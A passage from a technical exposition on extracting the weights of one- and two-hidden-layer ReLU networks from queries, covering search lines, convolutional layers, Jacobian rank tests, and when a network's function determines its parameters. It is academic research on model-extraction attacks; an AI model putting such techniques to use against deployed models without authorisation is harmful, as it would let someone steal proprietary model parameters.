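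The direction does not have to be special. The line (0.6t, 0.8t), which also passes through the origin, is enough for all the two-dimensional examples so far.

| Network | Kinks on the x-axis | Kinks on the line (0.6t, 0.8t) |
|---|---|---|
| φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(y − 1) | x = 2 only | t = 0.91 and 1.25 |
| φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x − y − 2) | x = 2, from both neurons | t = −10 and 0.91 |
| φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(x − y − 2) | none | t = −10 and 0.91 |
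| φ(x + y − 1) − 2φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x − y − 3) | x = 1, 2 and 3, but bisection can miss them | t = −15, 0.71 and 0.91 |

On this line, no two pieces of any of the four networks have the same affine function, so bisection finds every kink if the starting interval is wide enough.

A random line avoids the first two problems with probability one. The hyperplane of a neuron with weights w is parallel to the line only if ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, where v is the line's direction. These directions have zero area on the sphere, like the equator on a globe. Two different hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of dimension d − 2, which is a point in the plane and a line in three-dimensional space. A random line misses such a set with probability one.

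The random base point matters for this second argument because in a network without biases (such as those of Milli and colleagues), any search line through the origin meets all the hyperplanes at that same point.

Repeated pieces are harder to avoid by choosing another line. Suppose the search line passes through two cells in which the network computes the affine functions A and B. If A and B differ somewhere, they agree at most on a hyperplane. A random line does not lie inside that hyperplane, so the two pieces have different functions on the line, as in the last row of the table. But if A and B are the same function on the whole input space, they are the same on every line. For a network with a single input, such as g, there is no other line to try.

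Such networks also exist in higher dimensions. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* attributes the failure of binary search to repeated slopes, and points out that a network with many linear dependencies among its weight vectors can have them on any random line. A simple case is

φ(x + y − 1) − 2φ(x + y − 2) + φ(x + y − 3),

a ridge between two parallel lines. Every line that crosses the ridge starts and ends in a region where the function is zero.

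The neurons don't have to be parallel, as this network demonstrates:

φ(x + y − 1) + φ(x − y − 3) − 2φ(x − 2).

This network also equals g on the x-axis. Its three hyperplanes all pass through (2, −1), and the function is zero both where all three neurons are inactive and where all three are active. Any line within 45 degrees of the x-axis crosses both of these regions, so bisection may still miss the kinks for half of all directions. In the other half, no two linear pieces along the line are the same, so bisection works. Trying a few random lines is therefore enough for this network, but the ridge requires a scan in small steps.

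Two cells have the same affine function only if the terms u_j(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j) of the neurons that switch between them, with the appropriate signs, sum to exactly zero. Linearly dependent weight vectors, which any network with more neurons than inputs has, are not enough to cause this. Weights drawn at random satisfy such an equation with probability zero. A random line thus removes the coincidences due to the axis, leaving only the repeated pieces that are part of the function itself.

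### How close a random line comes to missing a neuron

A probability of one does not guarantee any margin. If the line is almost parallel to a hyperplane, the crossing lies far away. For a hyperplane with unit normal n at distance D from the base point, the kink lies at a distance of

|t| = D / |⟨n, v⟩|

along the line. The quantity to bound from below is therefore |⟨n, v⟩|, for every neuron at once.

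By symmetry, ⟨n, v⟩ has the same distribution as the first coordinate v₁ of a uniformly random unit vector. For d ≥ 3, the density of v₁ is

p(s) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d − 1)/2)) · (1 − s²)^((d − 3)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The density is largest at s = 0, so the probability that |v₁| is below ε is at most 2ε·p(0). A standard inequality for the gamma function, Γ(a + ½) ≤ √a · Γ(a), with a = (d − 1)/2, gives p(0) ≤ √(d/(2π)). Hence

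P(|⟨n, v⟩| < ε) ≤ ε√(2d/π).

In the plane the density has a different shape, but the exact probability there is (2/π)·arcsin ε, which is at most ε, so the bound still holds. For q neurons, the probability that at least one of them falls below ε is at most q times as large. Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability η gives the margin: with probability at least 1 − η, every neuron satisfies

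|⟨n_j, v⟩| ≥ (η/q)·√(π/(2d)).

The hyperplane of the tilted neuron φ(0.001x + y − 1) is about 1 away from the origin. On a random line through the origin, the neuron's kink has a 99 per cent chance of being within about 113 of the origin, but on the x-axis the kink is at x = 1000.

With 784 inputs, 100 neurons and η = 0.01, the margin is 4.5·10⁻⁶. If every hyperplane is within a distance of 1 from the base point, all the kinks lie within about 220,000 of it, so finding each kink takes 18 more halvings than it would on an interval from −1 to 1. Most of this increase comes from requiring one line to work for all 100 neurons with 99 per cent certainty, and the factor √d contributes little.

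Searching along a second line helps far more than searching the first more finely. Each neuron has to cross only one of the two lines at a reasonable angle, and the probability that it fails on both is the square of the probability that it fails on one. For the same network and η, the margin rises a hundredfold to 4.5·10⁻⁴. The extractor then finds many neurons twice and has to merge the duplicates, as Daniely and Granot do in the algorithm for their Theorem 2.

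Lemma 2.9 of *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* gives a similar margin for a single neuron by writing v as a Gaussian vector divided by its length. In high dimensions, the margin derived above is about 2.5 times larger, but both shrink as 1/√d.

Milli and colleagues avoid the dependence on d by drawing both the base point and the direction from a standard Gaussian, without scaling the direction to length one. For a neuron without a bias, the position t of the kink is the ratio of two independent standard normal variables, whatever the dimension, and t falls outside the interval from −l to l with probability at most 2/(πl). They choose l = h², so for 100 neurons the chance that any kink lies outside the interval is at most 0.64 per cent.

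Their bound on the spacing between kinks, by contrast, is very loose. For 100 neurons with orthogonal rows and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, it guarantees a spacing of only about 10⁻¹⁰. In this case the positions of any two kinks are independent and each follows a Cauchy distribution, so they lie within ε of each other with probability exactly (2/π)·arctan(ε/2), which is at most ε/π. Summing this over all 4,950 pairs guarantees a spacing of about 6·10⁻⁶ at the same failure probability. The search could therefore stop about 16 halvings earlier than under the general bound.

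The axes can be at least as good as random directions when the extractor may use only inputs without negative coordinates, as in Theorem 2. If a neuron with a non-zero bias changes state anywhere in the permitted region, it also changes state on at least one half-axis. Suppose the bias b is negative. The neuron is inactive at the origin and can become active only if some weight w_i is positive, in which case it becomes active along the i-th half-axis at −b/w_i. The argument for a positive bias is the same with the signs reversed.

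A random ray from the origin offers no such guarantee. The neuron φ(x − 10y − 1) is active only in a narrow wedge next to the positive x-axis, and a random ray in the permitted quadrant has only about a 6 per cent chance of entering it. Here it is better to keep the half-axes and shift each by a small random vector with positive coordinates. The shift separates the crossings of hyperplanes that meet a half-axis at the same point, and if it is small enough, no crossing disappears.

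### Zeros in convolutional layers

Exact zeros are unlikely in a fully connected layer with random weights, but some architectures contain them by design. In a convolutional layer, each neuron processes a small patch of the image, and all the neurons of one filter apply the same weights and bias to different patches. For example, a 5 by 5 filter that moves one pixel at a time without padding fits in 24 · 24 = 576 positions on a 28 by 28 pixel image, which gives 576 neurons. Each neuron has 25 weights that may be non-zero and 759 that are exactly zero, so its hyperplane is parallel to 759 of the 784 axes.

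If the first axis corresponds to the top-left pixel, only one of the 576 patches contains it. Algorithm 6 therefore finds at most one neuron per filter and treats the other 575 as part of the affine remainder. Any sparse first layer causes the same problem, whether the zeros come from its design or from pruning.

Searching every axis in turn, as in the first version of Daniely and Granot's paper, reaches all the neurons, but shared weights can then cause coincidences. Consider a one-dimensional image and the symmetric filter (1, 2, 1) with bias −1. Three of its neurons contain the third pixel:

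φ(x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 1), φ(x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 1) and φ(x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ − 1).

On the x₃-axis, the middle neuron switches at 1/2 and the outer two switch at 1. If all the output weights are 1, the subtraction at 1 returns x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ − 2, a false neuron that spans five pixels instead of three. The same happens on the axis of every pixel away from the edges.

Daniely and Granot write in their discussion that their assumptions make it feasible to reconstruct convolutional networks. Taken literally, this contradicts Definition 1, because a filter smaller than the image always leaves some weights at zero, so the network is not δ-regular for any δ. Their lemma that irregular networks have measure zero doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it assumes every weight can vary independently. In the example, the 576 neurons would have 452,160 free weights and biases if the layer were fully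 connected, but the filter has only 26. Convolutional networks therefore also have measure zero, and all of them are among the irregular networks that the lemma excludes.

The claim is more reasonable if it refers to the method rather than the definition. On a random line, the zeros cause no problem, since almost every direction changes the pixels of every patch. For a single filter, the 576 weight vectors are linearly independent, because a combination of shifted copies of a filter corresponds to a product of two polynomials, which is zero only if one of the factors is zero. Repeated pieces therefore cannot occur as long as the output weights are non-zero, and the method of Milli and colleagues would also apply if the filter had no bias. So Algorithm 6 could extract a convolutional layer followed directly by a weighted sum once the extractor changes the line. But Daniely and Granot don't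 prove this, and their theorem for two hidden layers assumes that the first layer is no wider than the input. In the example, this allows only one filter, since two would give 1,152 neurons for 784 pixels.

Many convolutional networks also contain max pooling, which passes on only the largest response in a small group of neighbouring positions. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) presents an extraction attack on such networks and argues that methods for fully connected networks do not carry over. Pooling hides the kink of any neuron whose response is not the largest in its group and adds kinks where two responses tie for the largest. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) calls these ties pooling switching points and distinguishes them from the kinks of neurons in convolutional and fully connected layers.

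At a tie, the usual subtraction gives the difference between two responses. With three pixels and the filter (1, 2), the responses are x₁ + 2x₂ + b and x₂ + 2x₃ + b, and their difference is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. An extractor who expects a neuron would record weights of 1, 1 and −2, which are not the weights of the filter. The bias b cancels because both positions share it, so every tie between two positions of the same filter lies on a hyperplane through the origin. If b is positive, all of these hyperplanes meet the coordinate axes at the same critical point, the origin. A random base point separates them, but the extractor must still identify which kinks are ties.

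*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers the existing polynomial-time attacks inapplicable to its larger convolutional models for two reasons that a better search line would not address. The models compute with 16-bit numbers, whereas the attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and the models' layers can be wider than their inputs.

### A rank test for networks with several outputs

So far, each query has returned a single number. A classifier usually computes one score per class, and if the extractor can see all of them, a double crossing becomes easier to recognise. For m outputs, the output weight of neuron j is a vector u_j of m numbers. The gradient becomes a Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. When neuron j alone switches, the Jacobian changes by

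ΔJ = ±u_j w_jᵀ.

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of w_j, so its rank is one. If two neurons switch at the same point, the change is a sum of two such matrices, and its rank is two unless the vectors u₁ and u₂ are multiples of each other. (The weight vectors cannot be, because two different hyperplanes that meet in a point are not parallel.)

The two networks that crossed the x-axis at x = 2 can serve as the two outputs of one network:

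F(x, y) = ( φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x − y − 2), φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(x − y − 2) ).

At (2, 0) the first row of the Jacobian changes by (2, 1) and the second by (0, 3). These changes are not multiples of each other, so the change in the Jacobian has rank two, which means at least two neurons have switched. The first output alone would have given a false neuron, and the second alone would have shown no kink along the search line.

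In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) prove the rank-one formula for two adjacent cells that differ in the state of one neuron, in networks of any depth. They also note that a transition can be visible in the full vector of outputs but not in a single output. They write that if the cells are not adjacent, the difference generally has several significant singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions, and the rank is the number of non-zero ones. In the example, the singular values are about 3.3 and 1.8, whereas for the first neuron alone they would be about 3.2 and 0.

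This supports the test, although Abad and colleagues use the singular values for another purpose, to combine the rows of ΔJ into one more accurate estimate of the neuron's weights. In their experiments on one-hidden-layer networks with 784 inputs, computed in 32-bit arithmetic, the combined estimate had a smaller error in the direction of the weights than a single row did, by a factor of about 13 for random networks and 18 for trained ones. Combining the rows required no extra queries, because each query returns all the outputs. The two Jacobians take 2 · 785 = 1,570 queries, and the rank test can use the same data.

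A rank above one means that more than one neuron has switched, but it does not determine which ones. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) is the sum of the two real neurons' contributions, but the contributions of two false neurons with weights (2, 1) and (0, 3) have the same sum. The extractor has to separate the crossings with another line. Moving the search line up to y = 0.1 does so here, putting the kinks at x = 1.8 and x = 2.1.

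A rank of one does not rule out a second neuron. With a single output, the rank can never exceed one, so the test cannot detect a second neuron. With several outputs, the test fails if the two neurons have proportional output weights and becomes unreliable if the weights are nearly proportional. If the output weights in the example were (1, 1) and (1, 0.99) instead of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the singular values would be about 3.2 and 0.0095, and an error of 0.01 in the measured Jacobian could hide the second neuron.

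Low precision makes this worse. Abad and colleagues report that nearly all the single-neuron crossings they attempted were usable in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic only 2.4 per cent were usable for random networks and 1.1 per cent for trained ones.

The test also fails when two neurons have the same hyperplane. Their weight vectors are then multiples of each other, say w and cw. If both neurons become active on the same side, the change is (u₁ + cu₂)wᵀ, which has rank at most one for any output weights. No other search line can separate the two neurons, because they switch together everywhere.

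## When two neurons have the same hyperplane

Two neurons with the same hyperplane have proportional weights and biases, so after rescaling, either both compute φ(ℓ) for the same affine function ℓ, or one computes φ(ℓ) and the other φ(−ℓ).

### Neurons that merge or cancel

Suppose both neurons compute φ(ℓ), with output weights a and b. Their sum is

aφ(ℓ) + bφ(ℓ) = (a + b)φ(ℓ).

If ℓ = x + 2y − 2, the network 3φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(2x + 4y − 4) equals 3φ(ℓ) + 2φ(ℓ) = 5φ(ℓ). A network with two neurons, 7φ(ℓ) − 2φ(ℓ), computes the same function, as does a network with a hundred copies of φ(ℓ), each with an output weight of 0.05. Queries reveal the total of 5 but not how it is divided among neurons, so they cannot determine the number of neurons either.

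If the neurons are active on opposite sides, φ(−ℓ) = φ(ℓ) − ℓ gives

aφ(ℓ) + bφ(−ℓ) = (a + b)φ(ℓ) − bℓ.

With a = 3 and b = 2 this is 5φ(ℓ) − 2ℓ. The gradient goes from −2·(1, 2) to 3·(1, 2) across the hyperplane, so it changes by 5·(1, 2), exactly as it does for 5φ(ℓ). If the two neurons are the whole network, the slopes on the two sides still give 2 and 3 separately. In a larger network they may not, because for any number t

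aφ(ℓ) + bφ(−ℓ) = (a + t)φ(ℓ) + (b − t)φ(−ℓ) − tℓ,

and other neurons may be able to supply the term −tℓ. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, give an example with six neurons:

φ(x) − φ(−x) + φ(y) − φ(−y) − φ(x + y) + φ(−x − y) = 0.

The three opposite pairs contribute x, y and −(x + y), so the left side sums to zero. If a network contains these six neurons, adding any nonzero multiple of the left side changes their output weights but not the network's output.

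The change of slope disappears when a + b = 0. Two neurons active on the same side then cancel, as in 2φ(ℓ) − φ(2ℓ) = 0, while two active on opposite sides sum to an affine function, as in φ(ℓ) − φ(−ℓ) = ℓ. In both cases the hyperplane contains no critical points, unless other neurons' hyperplanes cross it.

Adding a cancelling pair of neurons to a network widens it without changing its function, so the function sets no upper limit on the width. The width is at least the number of critical hyperplanes, because each neuron produces at most one. Even the smallest network that computes the function may need more neurons than that. For example, 5φ(ℓ) − 2ℓ has one critical hyperplane, but a single neuron cannot compute it, because a neuron is flat on one side of its hyperplane and this function slopes on both.

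### What the extraction algorithm returns

Definition 1 excludes coincident neurons by requiring each critical hyperplane to correspond to a single neuron. The "distance" condition would not exclude them, because it applies only to different critical hyperplanes and two coincident neurons share the same one.

Algorithm 6 nevertheless handles them correctly. Consider

N(x, y) = 3φ(x + 2y − 2) + 2φ(−x − 2y + 2).

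On the x-axis the extractor finds one kink, at x = 2. The affine function is −2x − 4y + 4 on the left and 3x + 6y − 6 on the right, and the difference is 5x + 10y − 10. The slope along the axis rises from −2 to 3, so the output weight is +1 and the recovered neuron is φ(5x + 10y − 10). Subtracting it from N leaves −2x − 4y + 4 on both sides of the hyperplane, and the result is

φ(5x + 10y − 10) − 2x − 4y + 4.

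At (0, 0) this formula and N both give 4, and at (0, 3) both give 12. The extractor has recovered the function, but represents it as one neuron plus an affine term instead of two neurons.

The same happens in general. Group the neurons of any one-hidden-layer network by hyperplane and apply the two identities to each group. The network becomes

N(x) = Σ A_k φ(ℓ_k(x)) + (an affine function),

with a different hyperplane for each k and no A_k equal to zero. The extra affine function is the same on both sides of every kink, so it drops out of the subtraction. It has no effect on convexity, and it cannot make two different pieces equal. At the end the extractor measures it along with the leftovers from wrong signs. Theorem 1 therefore remains true, as a statement about the function, without the single-neuron condition. The cost even falls, because the extractor searches once per critical hyperplane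 rather than once per neuron.

The condition matters for parameter recovery. Daniely and Granot argue that exact reconstruction, unlike approximate reconstruction, can reveal a network's width, but this works only if the extractor can count one neuron per kink.

But the condition does not fully guarantee the correct neuron count, because it concerns only critical hyperplanes, and a cancelling pair has none. Adding 2φ(x + y − 5) − φ(2x + 2y − 10) to the 0.01-regular network worked by hand earlier leaves the function unchanged. The network therefore still satisfies Definition 1, but it now has four neurons and the extractor finds only two. Daniely and Granot remark that every first-layer neuron's hyperplane is critical, but this is an extra assumption that the count depends on.

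### Parallel hyperplanes stay separable

Two different parallel hyperplanes cause no such ambiguity, although Definition 1 excludes them too. The pair that Algorithm 6 recovered earlier is the case g = 5 of

φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x + 2y − 2 − g).

The function determines both hyperplanes for every g > 0, although a small g makes the search harder. The neurons merge into 2φ(x + 2y − 2) only at g = 0, yet Definition 1 excludes the whole family.

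No single-input network with two or more kinks is δ-regular for any δ. With one input, every unit normal is 1 or −1, so the "distance" between any two kinks is zero. The lemma that irregular networks have measure zero therefore needs at least two inputs.

A weaker condition would be enough even for the test for networks with two hidden layers. As the extractor moves within one hyperplane, its distance from a parallel hyperplane stays constant, so the parallel hyperplane causes no problem if that distance is larger than the test's steps.

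### When two networks compute the same function

For networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks, Petzka and colleagues determine all the ways in which different weights can give the same function. They allow an output bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. Their first step is to simplify the network:

1. Remove every neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. If the incoming weights are zero but the bias is positive, add the neuron's constant contribution to the output bias.
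2. Merge neurons that are active on the same side of the same hyperplane.
3. Replace each opposite pair by one neuron and an affine function, and collect all the affine functions into one. (Petzka and colleagues write its non-constant part as a single opposite pair, so that the result is still a ReLU network.)

Suppose two simplified networks compute the same function. When the input crosses the hyperplane of neuron j at a point on no other hyperplane, the gradient of the first network changes by u_j w_j or its negative, which is not zero. The gradient of the second network must change by the same amount there, so the second network has a neuron with the same hyperplane and, up to sign, the same product of output weight and incoming weights. The two networks can therefore differ only in the side on which each neuron is active and in the affine part.

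By the identity φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, reversing a set J of neurons changes the function by

Σ_{j∈J} u_j(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j).

If neither network has a separate affine term, this sum must be a constant that the output bias can absorb, or zero if there is no output bias. This is the second theorem of Petzka and colleagues. If all the hyperplanes are different and this sum is not constant for any non-empty set J, the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling.

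Parallel neurons provide a small example of an ambiguous sign:

φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(x + 2y − 7) = φ(−x − 2y + 2) − φ(−x − 2y + 7) + 5.

Both sides are zero where x + 2y < 2, rise to 5 and then stay constant. An extractor can locate both lines but cannot tell which version the owner has stored. If the network has no output bias, the right-hand version is impossible because it includes the constant 5. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* by Stock and Gribonval (2021) accordingly defines identifiability relative to a set of permitted alternatives, such as networks without biases, sparse networks or convolutional ones, and to the inputs the extractor may use. For one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval prove uniqueness for irreducible networks without what they call twin neurons.

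An ordinary-looking arrangement of hyperplanes does not guarantee uniqueness either. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the example

φ(x + y − 2) + φ(−x − 1) + φ(−y − 1) − 6 = φ(−x − y + 2) + φ(x + 1) + φ(y + 1) − 10.

The three lines form a triangle, so no two are parallel and they don't all meet at one point. But the three functions inside φ on the left add up to the constant −4, so the output bias can offset the effect of reversing all three neurons. Ramakrishnan presents this as a counterexample to a published lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick that certain geometric conditions on the network imply uniqueness.

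Definition 1 would exclude this particular network because two of its lines are parallel to an axis. It does not exclude

φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(2x − y + 3) + φ(−3x − y − 1).

As in the opening three-neuron example, which has no biases, the functions inside φ add up to zero, so reversing the signs of all three neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, even without an output bias. At (0, 0), both versions give 3. The network's kinks lie at −3/2, −1/3 and 2 on the x-axis and at −1, 1 and 3 on the y-axis, and it meets every condition of Definition 1 for δ = 0.01. The function of a δ-regular network therefore does not always determine its neurons' signs.

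Ramakrishnan proves that these are the only sources of ambiguity. Two one-hidden-layer networks compute the same function only if they agree after removing and merging neurons or their difference reduces to opposite pairs whose affine contributions cancel. Ramakrishnan also shows that a network is unique if no output weight is zero, no two neurons share a hyperplane, and no combination of the vectors u_j w_j with coefficients 0, 1 and −1 is zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Networks that violate this condition satisfy at least one polynomial equation in their weights, so they form a set of measure zero.

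The coefficient −1 makes this condition stricter than necessary. The network φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x + 2y − 7) violates it because the two vectors u_j w_j are equal, so their difference is zero. But reversing neurons only produces sums of these vectors over nonempty subsets, which here are (1, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 4). None is zero, so the function determines this network's weights.

A wide network has too many subsets of neurons to check each one directly, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. If the rows are linearly independent, as in the setting of Milli and colleagues, no check is necessary because no such sum can be zero. The same argument covers the 576 neurons of a single convolutional filter in the earlier example, provided their output weights are non-zero.

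### The comparison with tanh

Networks that use the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU have fewer ambiguities. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a neuron's incoming weights, bias and output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, with no affine remainder.

| Neurons in one hidden layer | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output weight, or zero incoming weights | removable | removable |
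| Inputs ℓ and cℓ, with c positive and not 1 | merge | remain distinct |
| Inputs ℓ and −ℓ | merge, leaving an affine term | merge with no remainder |
| Freedom left after removing and merging | order, positive scale and sometimes sign | order and sign |

In 1992 Sussmann proved the uniqueness result for tanh networks with one hidden layer. As Petzka and colleagues summarise it, two networks from which no neuron can be removed compute the same function exactly when they differ by reordering and sign reversals. In terms of the table, the network must have no zero output weights, no neurons with constant input and no two neurons whose inputs are equal or opposite, but two neurons may share a hyperplane.

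The second row of the table is the important difference, and complex numbers explain it. For complex inputs, tanh has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at ±πi/2, ±3πi/2 and so on. Along a search line, the neuron tanh(wt + b) therefore has poles at complex values of t, all with real part −b/w and spaced π/|w| apart. The real part gives the position of the hyperplane, and the spacing gives the size of the weight. A ReLU kink also gives the position, but it reveals the weight only as a product with the output weight.

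Neurons with the same hyperplane can share poles. For example, every pole of tanh(ℓ) is also a pole of tanh(3ℓ). But tanh(3ℓ) also has poles at ℓ = ±πi/6, closer to the real axis than any pole of tanh(ℓ), so the two neurons cannot cancel.

Stock and Gribonval report that Fefferman also used complex analysis in 1994 to derive conditions under which a deeper tanh network's function determines its parameters. Deeper ReLU networks have ambiguities beyond those described here. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as a network with one. Reordering, rescaling and sign reversals cannot turn one into the other, because they preserve the number of layers.

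## Two hidden layers and the further conditions they need

In a network with two hidden layers, a kink on the search line may come from either layer, and the extractor has to work out which. The extractor also cannot feed inputs to the second layer directly. Theorem 3 of Daniely and Granot overcomes both difficulties, but it needs further conditions. The network is

h = φ(Wx + b),  N(x) = Σ u_k φ(⟨v_k, h⟩ + c_k),

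where W has one row for each of the d₁ first-layer neurons, φ acts on each coordinate separately, and the sum runs over the d₂ second-layer neurons. Let F be the function from h to the output, so that N(x) = F(h). Apart from the conditions already described, the theorem assumes the following:

- W is surjective, which means that Wx can take any value as x varies. This holds exactly when the rows of W are linearly independent, so d₁ can be at most d.
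- Each critical hyperplane of the second layer belongs to one second-layer neuron and one first-layer state, that is, one set of active first-layer neurons.
- F has non-zero partial derivatives. At every h without negative coordinates, the slope of F along each coordinate is non-zero in both directions.

An extractor who knows neither d₁ nor d₂ can then find, in polynomial time, a formula that equals N on every input. The procedure uses random test points and fails with probability at most about 2^(−d). As with one hidden layer, the formula contains an extra affine term, but here the term is affine in h rather than x.

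### Listing candidate hyperplanes

A network with two inputs and two neurons in each layer is enough to follow all four stages:

h₁ = φ(x + y − 1), h₂ = φ(x − y + 2),
N = A + B, with A = φ(2h₁ + h₂ + 1) and B = φ(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 1).

The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are independent. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, A is always active, so the partial derivatives of F are (2, 1) where B is inactive and (1, 3) where B is active, all of which are nonzero.

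In the first stage, the extractor finds all the kinks on the first axis and measures a hyperplane at each, as it does for a network with one hidden layer.

| Stretch of the x-axis | Active neurons | N around that stretch |
|---|---|---|
| x < −2 | A | 1 |
| −2 < x < −1.5 | h₂, A | x − y + 3 |
| −1.5 < x < 1 | h₂, A, B | 3x − 3y + 6 |
| x > 1 | h₁, h₂, A, B | 4x − 2y + 5 |

Subtracting neighbouring functions gives x − y + 2, 2x − 2y + 3 and x + y − 1. The candidates are therefore the lines x − y = −2, x − y = −1.5 and x + y = 1.

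The list stays short even in larger networks. The first layer causes at most d₁ kinks on a line, which divide it into at most d₁ + 1 intervals. Within each interval, the input of a second-layer neuron is affine, so it crosses zero at most once. The line therefore has at most d₁ + d₂(d₁ + 1) kinks, or 395 for layers of 10 and 35 neurons. Away from the axis, a single second-layer neuron can have up to 2^(d₁) − 1 critical hyperplanes, one for each first-layer state with at least one active neuron. The extractor needs only those that cross the axis.

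The list must include every first-layer hyperplane. Each one crosses the axis because it is δ-general, but the crossing must also cause a kink in N. Daniely and Granot use surjectivity and the partial derivatives to show that it does. Since the rows are independent, some direction changes the input of neuron j alone. Along this direction, h is constant on one side of neuron j's hyperplane, and only h_j grows on the other. Since F has a non-zero slope in h_j, the slope of N changes from zero to a non-zero value at the hyperplane. They conclude in Lemma 8 that every point of a first-layer hyperplane is critical, including the point on the axis.

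### Sorting the candidates by layer

The same lemma provides the test for the second stage. A first-layer hyperplane consists entirely of critical points, whereas the boundary of a second-layer neuron usually changes direction. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls such a boundary a bent hyperplane and defines it as the preimage of a hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. In the example, B switches where −h₁ + 2h₂ = 1. This boundary follows the line x − y = −1.5 where h₁ is zero and the line x − 3y = −4 where h₁ is active. It bends at (−0.25, 1.25), on the hyperplane of h₁.

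*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* proves that, outside a set of measure zero, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. (The proof assumes that N has a different affine function on the two sides of every boundary.) Its algorithm tests a candidate hyperplane by sampling points on it far from the starting point and checking whether they are critical. Daniely and Granot choose the points more deliberately. Their Algorithm 7 takes a candidate P with its known critical point x and, for every other candidate Q on the list,

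1. picks a point of P on the opposite side of Q from x,
2. moves it by a random amount within P, so that it is unlikely to lie on or very near another boundary, and
3. checks whether the new point is critical.

If any of these points is not critical, P belongs to the second layer. Otherwise the extractor keeps P as a first-layer hyperplane. The extractor does not need to identify first which other candidates come from the first layer, because a first-layer hyperplane passes every test and a second-layer one fails when Q is a first-layer hyperplane.

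For the candidate x − y = −1.5, the known critical point is (−1.5, 0), where x + y < 1. The point (0.5, 2) is on the same line but on the other side of x + y = 1. For small ε, the outputs at (0.5 − ε, 2), (0.5, 2) and (0.5 + ε, 2) are 4.5 − 3ε, 4.5 and 4.5 + 3ε. The slope does not change at (0.5, 2), so the extractor discards the candidate.

The candidate x − y = −2 passes the corresponding test. Its point (0, 2) is also beyond x + y = 1, but the slope in x rises there from 2 to 3. The line x + y = 1 also passes, because the slope rises from 0 to 2 at (−1, 2), which is beyond both other candidates. The extractor has found the two first-layer hyperplanes and determined that d₁ = 2.

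With 395 candidates, comparing every pair would take about 156,000 tests. The probability bound behind the test also assumes step sizes that shrink exponentially with d₁ + d₂, which may become too small for finite-precision arithmetic.

### A conflict between the conditions

The candidates x − y = −2 and x − y = −1.5 are parallel, so their "distance" in the sense of Definition 1 is zero, and the example is not δ-regular for any δ.

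Changing the weights would not help. When an input x activates only first-layer neuron i, a second-layer neuron with weights v and bias c has pre-activation v_i(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i) + c, so its boundary there is parallel to neuron i's hyperplane. Surjectivity guarantees that such inputs exist. As with Theorem 2, a second-layer neuron with a non-zero bias that switches anywhere on the permitted values of h also switches on one of the half-axes, where only one first-layer neuron is active. It therefore has a critical hyperplane parallel to a first-layer one.

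Taken literally, Theorem 3 therefore covers only networks whose second layer never switches, which are in effect networks with one hidden layer. Daniely and Granot overlook this in their lemma that almost all networks are regular. For two hidden layers, their proof treats each piece of a second-layer boundary as a neuron with its own randomly perturbed weights, but the direction of these particular pieces depends only on w_i.

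The weaker condition suggested earlier resolves the conflict, since it requires only that parallel hyperplanes be further apart than the steps of the test. Almost all weights satisfy it if the steps are small enough. In Algorithm 7, the extractor skips any candidate parallel to P, because P lies entirely on one side of it. If the first layer has at least two neurons, their independent rows cannot both be parallel to P's normal, so at least one useful comparison remains.

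### Finding the signs

The signs of the first-layer neurons must be correct, so the third stage determines each one with the test that Carlini and colleagues use for hidden layers no wider than the input.

To find the sign of h₁, the extractor starts at (1, 0) and moves along (1, 1), which leaves the input of h₂ unchanged. N is 9 at (1, 0) and (1 − ε, −ε), but 9 + 2ε at (1 + ε, ε). So h₁ is active at (1 + ε, ε), and its input is x + y − 1 rather than 1 − x − y. Such a direction exists because W is surjective, and the output changes on the active side because the partial derivative of F is non-zero. A step from (−2, 0) along (1, −1) likewise confirms the sign of h₂.

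Shen and colleagues use a similar test to find the width of a layer. If the extractor has overlooked a neuron, the chosen direction will generally change that neuron's input as well, and the output will change on both sides. In the example, an extractor who knew only h₁ might step along the x-axis from (1, 0) and find 9 + 4ε on one side and 9 − 3ε on the other. Shen and colleagues increase their guess for the width one neuron at a time until the output stays the same on exactly one side. Their other method uses a guess that is too large, so that the recovered weight vectors of the next layer end in one zero for each excess neuron. These methods recovered unknown widths and depths in their experiments, whereas Daniely and Granot's theorem takes the number of layers as given.

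### Setting the inputs of the second layer

In the fourth stage, the extractor uses the recovered first layer to control the inputs of the second. For any target h without negative coordinates, surjectivity guarantees a solution of Wx + b = h, and φ leaves the result unchanged. In the example the solution is

x = (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2, y = (h₁ − h₂ + 3)/2.

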